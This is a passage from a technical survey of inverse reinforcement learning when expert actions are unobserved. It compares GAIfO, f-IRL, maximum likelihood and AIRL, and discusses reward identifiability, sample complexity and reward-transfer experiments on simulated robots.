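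Kim and colleagues prove a similar bound for occupancy measures, assuming that their tolerances don't exclude any reward they want to recover. With one demonstrator, the optimal expert loses at most ε plus the sum of the absolute differences between its occupancy measure and the demonstrator's.

In Batra's example, let ε = 0.01 and let g = r(1) − r(0), which lies between −1 and 1. For the expert that always takes b, the relaxed set contains all rewards with g ≥ −0.035, compared with g ≥ 0 for exact optimality. If the estimate of d(1) is 0.005 too low, the relaxed set still contains every reward with g > 0, whereas exact optimality excludes them all. For the expert that takes a in state 0 and b in state 1, the single value g = 0 widens to the range from −0.16 to 0.044.

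The relaxed set contains many uninformative rewards. The expert's loss is proportional to the scale of the reward, so any reward that varies by no more than ε across states fits any behaviour. In the two-step example with the wrong estimate of P, a tolerance of δ/2 readmits the reward with r(s₊) = 1 and r(s₋) = −1, but its opposite remains in the set. With this tolerance, the researcher avoids drawing the wrong conclusion but still can't determine which state the expert prefers.

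To test whether a reward belongs to the enlarged reward set, the researcher replaces the fibre with all points of M whose marginals are within η of the estimate, and accepts the reward if the highest return over these points is within ε of the highest return over M. This still takes two linear programs. The search needs a different mixed-integer form, because a nearly optimal expert may use actions with small penalties. The either-or conditions can instead describe the best point among those with marginals within η of the estimate, and one more linear inequality keeps its return within ε of the highest return over M.

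### How much data is needed

If the researcher samples n states independently from d, the expected sum of the absolute errors is at most √(|S|/n), so |S|/η² samples are enough to reduce it to η. For a process with 100 states and η = 0.05, that is 40,000 samples. When the researcher knows P and assumes a state reward, this number doesn't depend on the number of actions.

Published guarantees for learning the whole feasible set assume recorded actions or a known policy. Metelli and colleagues consider a learner that knows the expert's policy and can sample the next state for any state and action. For a horizon of H steps, an accuracy of α and a failure probability of κ, the number of samples this learner needs in the worst case grows in proportion to

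H³|S||A| (|S| + log(1/κ)) / α²

and sampling all pairs equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, study learners that have to find out the expert's policy. They prove that the number of expert samples must grow at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the expert is deterministic and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

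When actions are recorded, one observation per state is enough to learn a deterministic policy. A randomised policy is harder to learn, because missing a rarely used action changes the estimated normal cone. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume a known minimum probability for every action the expert uses, and show that the required number of samples grows without limit as this minimum approaches zero. If an expert takes an action 1% of the time in some state, a researcher needs about 300 visits to that state for a 95% chance of seeing the action.

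Without recorded actions, even a deterministic expert can require a large sample. In the two-step example, a single recorded action shows that the expert takes a₁. A researcher who sees only states has to detect that s₊ follows with probability ½ + δ/4 instead of ½. Reducing the standard error to δ/4 takes 4/δ² runs, which is 2,500 for δ = 0.04.

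## What learning methods without expert actions recover

The linear programs above require a finite list of states and a known P. Researchers who train simulated robots usually have neither, so their methods use the learner's own attempts. After each attempt, the method compares the learner's states or transitions with those in the expert's record and uses the comparison as a reward for the next attempt. The reward can therefore depend only on quantities in that record. Each method must also return one policy, and sometimes one reward, where the data allow many.

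### Matching transitions

GAIfO, the method introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, matches the transition marginal ρ. It trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to estimate the probability g(s,s') that a move from s to s' came from the learner rather than the expert. The learner's reward for each move is −log g(s,s'), which is highest for moves typical of the expert. Once the learner has matched ρ, the best estimate is ½ for every move the expert makes. All these moves then have the same reward, so the discriminator contains no information about which of them the expert values. Fu and colleagues make the same point about GAIL, the older method GAIfO adapts, which compares state-action pairs.

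The theory behind GAIfO does include a search for a reward, written as a cost c(s,s'). The search maximises

min over π of c·ρ − c·ρᴱ − ψ(c)

where ρ is the transition marginal of π, ρᴱ is the expert's, and ψ is a regulariser, a penalty on the cost function itself. The first two terms add up to at most zero, and they equal zero exactly when the expert is optimal. Without ψ, every cost that explains the expert would be a solution. GAIfO's regulariser requires c to be negative and averages −c − log(1−eᶜ) over the expert's moves. This expression is smallest at c = −log 2. The solutions are therefore the negative costs that explain the expert and equal −log 2 on every move it makes.

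Suppose an expert in the process with X and Y switches at every step because it receives a reward of 10 for moving from X to Y and −1 for moving back. GAIfO's regulariser requires both moves to have the same cost, so it excludes this reward. The cost of staying can be any value that is at least −log 2 and less than zero. If it is −log 2, every policy is optimal, and a new learner that planned with this cost might never switch. GAIfO can still reproduce the switching because it trains its policy against the discriminator instead of planning with the final cost.

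Torabi and colleagues accept any policy that has the expert's transition marginal, because they want the learner to have the same effect on the environment, not to take the same actions. They leave out an entropy term to simplify the analysis. Gangwani and colleagues include one and describe the goal as finding the highest-entropy policy that matches ρ. In the gridworld with 11 copies of each action, this policy uses all the copies of an action equally often. An expert that always uses the copy with the lowest penalty has a penalty of 1 per step, while a learner that follows the same path averages (1 + 10 × 5)/11, or about 4.6.

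### Matching state visits

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) matches the state marginal instead and returns a reward r(s). It alternates between training a policy to maximise r(s) plus an entropy bonus and adjusting r(s) to bring the policy's state marginal closer to the expert's. The distance can be any f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A new learner can be trained from scratch on the final reward, but not on GAIfO's discriminator.

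If every state has its own free reward, the derivative of the divergence with respect to r(s) is

cov( Σₜ h(dᴱ(sₜ)/d(sₜ)), number of visits to s ) / (αT)

Here cov is the covariance over the learner's runs, T is the length of a run, α is the weight of the entropy bonus, and d and dᴱ are the undiscounted state marginals of the learner and the expert. The function h depends on the chosen divergence but is always decreasing. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward of states that tend to occur in the same runs as states the learner visits too rarely.

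We can show that this procedure has no false stopping points. Suppose the derivative is zero for every state. The sum of h along a run is a weighted sum of the visits to each state, so its covariance with itself is also zero. The sum is then the same for every run, and its average is the same for the learner and the expert:

Σₛ h(dᴱ(s)/d(s)) (dᴱ(s) − d(s)) = 0

But h is smaller at states the expert visits more often than the learner does, and larger at states the expert visits less often. The differences dᴱ(s) − d(s) add up to zero, so their sum weighted by h would be negative unless the marginals were equal.

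The formula for the derivative is exact only when all the randomness comes from the learner's own choices. Ni and colleagues take the probability of a run to be proportional to its probability under the dynamics times exp(total reward/α). If the environment is random, this assumption makes lucky outcomes more likely, which no policy can do.

The maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues reaches the same kind of solution when it uses state rewards. Its gradient is zero when the discounted visits match, and the likelihood is concave if each state has a free reward, so it has no false stopping points either. When an exact match is possible, choosing likelihood or an f-divergence does not change the reward, apart from the effects of discounting and run length. The choice can matter when no policy matches the target exactly. This may happen in f-IRL, which also accepts a target density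 that the researcher specifies by hand, such as a bell curve around a goal.

| Method | Marginal it matches | Form of reward | Policy it selects from the fibre | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIfO | transitions | r(s,s') | any, or the most random with an entropy term | the same for all the expert's moves |
| f-IRL | state visits | r(s) | the most random | reusable state reward |
| Maximum likelihood with state rewards | discounted state visits | r(s) | the most random | reusable state reward |

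For the expert that switches between X and Y at every step, both state-reward methods return a constant reward and a learner that switches half the time. This is a small example of Torabi and colleagues' warning that matching state distributions can fail in cyclic tasks. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) makes the stronger claim that matching the state marginal does not count as imitation, because different policies can have the same marginal.

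Ni and colleagues claim that f-IRL recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state. Their claim relies on Fu and colleagues' theorem, so it has the same weakness when linked states do not rule out other shaping terms. If the true reward includes action costs, f-IRL can still match the expert's state visits, but the reward it learns explains all of the expert's behaviour as preferences between states.

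### The gap between matching transitions and matching actions

Yang and colleagues measure what a learner can still get wrong after it has matched the expert's transitions. Let q(a|s,s') be the probability that a policy took action a, given that it moved from s to s'. This is the policy's inverse dynamics model. The joint frequency of s, a and s' can be written in two ways:

μ(s,a) P(s'|s,a) = ρ(s,s') q(a|s,s')

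Now divide the learner's joint frequency by the expert's. If both face the same dynamics, P cancels on the left, which gives

μ(s,a)/μᴱ(s,a) = [ρ(s,s')/ρᴱ(s,s')] × [q(a|s,s')/qᴱ(a|s,s')]

The KL divergence between two distributions is the average of the logarithm of their ratio, taken over the first distribution. Taking logarithms and averaging over the learner's joint frequencies therefore gives

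KL(μ‖μᴱ) = KL(ρ‖ρᴱ) + E[log(q(a|s,s')/qᴱ(a|s,s'))]

The last term, the inverse-dynamics disagreement, is an average of KL divergences, so it is never negative. Matching state-action pairs exactly makes all three terms zero, while matching transitions exactly makes only the middle one zero. When the learner's occupancy measure is in the expert's transition fibre, the disagreement equals the whole divergence from μᴱ, so it measures how far the learner is from the expert within the fibre.

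Outside the fibre, the disagreement can be positive even if transitions identify every policy. The same identity holds at a single state, with action probabilities in place of μ and next-state probabilities in place of ρ. The table gives the three terms for different pairs of actions when the expert takes each action in the pair half the time and the learner always takes the first.

| Next-state probabilities of the two actions | Divergence in actions | Divergence in next states | Disagreement |
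|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) | 0.693 | 0.293 | 0.400 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

In the second row, the learner can remove the disagreement by matching the next-state frequencies, because only an equal mixture of the two actions produces them. In the third row, the frequencies already match, so the learner has no reason to change. The disagreement is zero for every pair of policies when each transition has only one possible action, which is Yang and colleagues' condition. If the actions' transition rows are linearly independent at every state, the disagreement is zero whenever the transitions match.

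Yang and colleagues cannot compute the disagreement because it depends on the expert's unknown inverse model. They prove that, once the transitions match, the disagreement is at most a constant minus the entropy of the learner's occupancy measure, and they add entropy terms to the objective to reduce this bound. They report that their method consistently outperforms other action-free methods on seven control tasks.

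However, the entropy terms favour the most random policy in the fibre, which need not be the expert's. If the expert always uses one of 11 copies, the disagreement is infinite for any learner that sometimes uses another, so no finite bound can hold. Randomness is better justified if the KL divergence is reversed, because an equal mixture of the copies is then at most log 11, or about 2.4, from any way the expert might choose among them, and every other mixture has a larger worst case. The most random policy is therefore a cautious guess about the expert's actions that is not based on evidence about them.

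### The claim that actions hardly matter

Cheng and colleagues argue that, in robotics, learning without actions is almost equivalent to learning with them. Their main proof uses the earlier argument that, in a deterministic environment, the equation of motion allows only one force, and hence one action, for each possible transition. Both inverse models then assign probability 1 to that action, so the disagreement is zero.

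The argument fails if different motor commands can produce the same net force. For example, if two motors drive the same joint and their forces add up, the commands (3,0) and (0,3) produce the same motion. If one motor uses more energy than the other, the expert may strongly prefer one of these commands, but state trajectories cannot reveal this preference.

Cheng and colleagues extend the result to small, bounded randomness by assuming that nearby actions have similar probability densities under each policy. If only a narrow range of actions can produce a given transition, both policies' densities are nearly constant over that range, so their inverse models are almost the same. A deterministic expert does not meet this assumption because it puts all its probability on one action. The range can also be wide, because duplicate actions can be far apart, like the two motor commands.

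Cheng and colleagues compared GAIL, which uses the expert's actions, with GAIfO on six simulated robot tasks. GAIfO had the higher average score on five. It scored 4,897 to GAIL's 4,765 on the humanoid and 3,382 to 3,270 on the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot. These differences are small compared with the reported standard errors. Both methods reached only about two-thirds of the expert's score on the half-cheetah.

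Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger gaps in earlier studies to unstable training and implementation details. When they removed input normalisation, which rescales the data before it enters the neural networks, GAIfO performed much worse than GAIL on a walking task. The experiments are good evidence that imitation can succeed without expert actions in deterministic robot simulators. They do not conflict with Yang and colleagues' gridworld results, because that gridworld deliberately includes duplicate actions, which Cheng and colleagues' proof assumes are absent.

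The near-equivalence also concerns imitation rather than reward recovery. Even if transitions determine the expert's actions exactly, the enlarged reward set shrinks only to the feasible reward set, which still contains every shaping term and every valid penalty on unused actions.

### What the AIRL experiments tested

Fu and colleagues tested whether learned rewards still work when the dynamics change. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses a discriminator with a special form:

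exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s))

Here f is the learned reward, which may include a separate shaping term, and π is the learner's policy. AIRL needs the expert's action to evaluate this formula on a demonstration, even when the learned reward depends only on the state.

The first test of AIRL used the random processes with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in state 0 and zero elsewhere. AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant when the learned reward depended only on the state. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version instead.

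At AIRL's theoretical optimum, f(s,a) equals log πᴱ(a|s), the logarithm of the expert's action probability. This is the shaped version of the true reward whose optimal value, including the entropy bonus, is zero in every state. It explains the expert perfectly under the original dynamics, but its shaping depends on those dynamics. When Fu and colleagues changed the transition matrix, a learner with the state-only reward performed optimally, while one with the state-action reward did only slightly better than a random policy.

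In a second test, they trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. They trained a new policy for the disabled ant on each learned reward and averaged the scores over five runs.

| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Policy copied from the original ant with GAIL | −58.8 |

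With the learned state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the original ant ran sideways. The copied policy did not move the ant forward at all. The learned reward clearly did better than the copied policy, although its score was only about two-fifths of what the true reward achieved.

State-only rewards did worse when the dynamics stayed the same. On the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one. Restricting the reward can therefore help it transfer while making it harder to reproduce the original behaviour. The demonstrations in all these experiments included actions, so the experiments test the effect of state-only rewards, not of missing actions.

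### Learning rewards from states alone

The transfer experiment by Zeng and colleagues seems to be the closest published test of learning a reward without actions. It also used the ant, and it compared f-IRL with their maximum-likelihood method. Both methods learned state-only rewards, which they can fit without the expert's actions. The table shows the results for two ways of using demonstrations from the original ant. The reward-transfer scores are the state-reward scores given earlier.

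| Method | Reward learned on the original ant, then transferred | Reward and policy learned directly on the disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 187.7 | 221.5 |
| f-IRL | 156.5 | 188.9 |
| True reward | 320.2 | 320.2 |

Both methods scored about 32 to 34 points higher when they learned directly on the disabled ant, possibly because the rewards learned on the original ant still depended partly on its dynamics. The table also lists AIRL's reward-transfer score as 130.3, the same as in Fu and colleagues' paper. AIRL's 2017 experiment used a different training algorithm, so comparisons with AIRL are less reliable than the one between f-IRL and maximum likelihood.

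The scores suggest that state-only demonstrations can produce a useful reward, but they don't measure how close it is to the true one. A reward that makes the disabled ant run well may still be incorrect at states that neither ant reached. It may also omit action penalties that had little effect in this task.

Most action-free methods aim to learn a policy, and recent work has focused on experts whose bodies or dynamics differ from the learner's. According to the survey *Learning from Observation*, methods typically match transitions if the expert and learner share the same dynamics, and state visits if they do not. A learner with different dynamics may be able to reach the expert's states but not make the same transitions between them. Matching state visits makes imitation possible in more cases, but leaves the policy and the reward more ambiguous.

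Gangwani and colleagues describe how GAIfO fails when the learner can't reproduce the expert's state transitions. The discriminator can then distinguish the learner from the expert perfectly and gives the learner no useful guidance. They train an "advisor" policy to produce the closest transitions that the learner's dynamics allow, while training the learner to imitate the advisor. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) keeps GAIfO's discriminator on state transitions, but uses the robot's own experience to estimate which demonstrated transitions are feasible and weights them accordingly. Both approaches change the behaviour that the learner tries to match, so a reward that explains the learner's adapted behaviour need not explain the expert's.

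A direct test of reward recovery would use a small process with a known reward, hide the expert's actions, and compare the recovered rewards with the true one. The literature seems to lack such tests. To show what missing actions hide, the process would need actions whose transition rows duplicate or mix those of other actions but whose rewards differ. Hiding the actions in Fu and colleagues' random processes would not be enough. If the four transition rows at each state come from a continuous distribution over 16 next states, they are linearly independent with probability one, so exact transitions would still determine the expert's policy.
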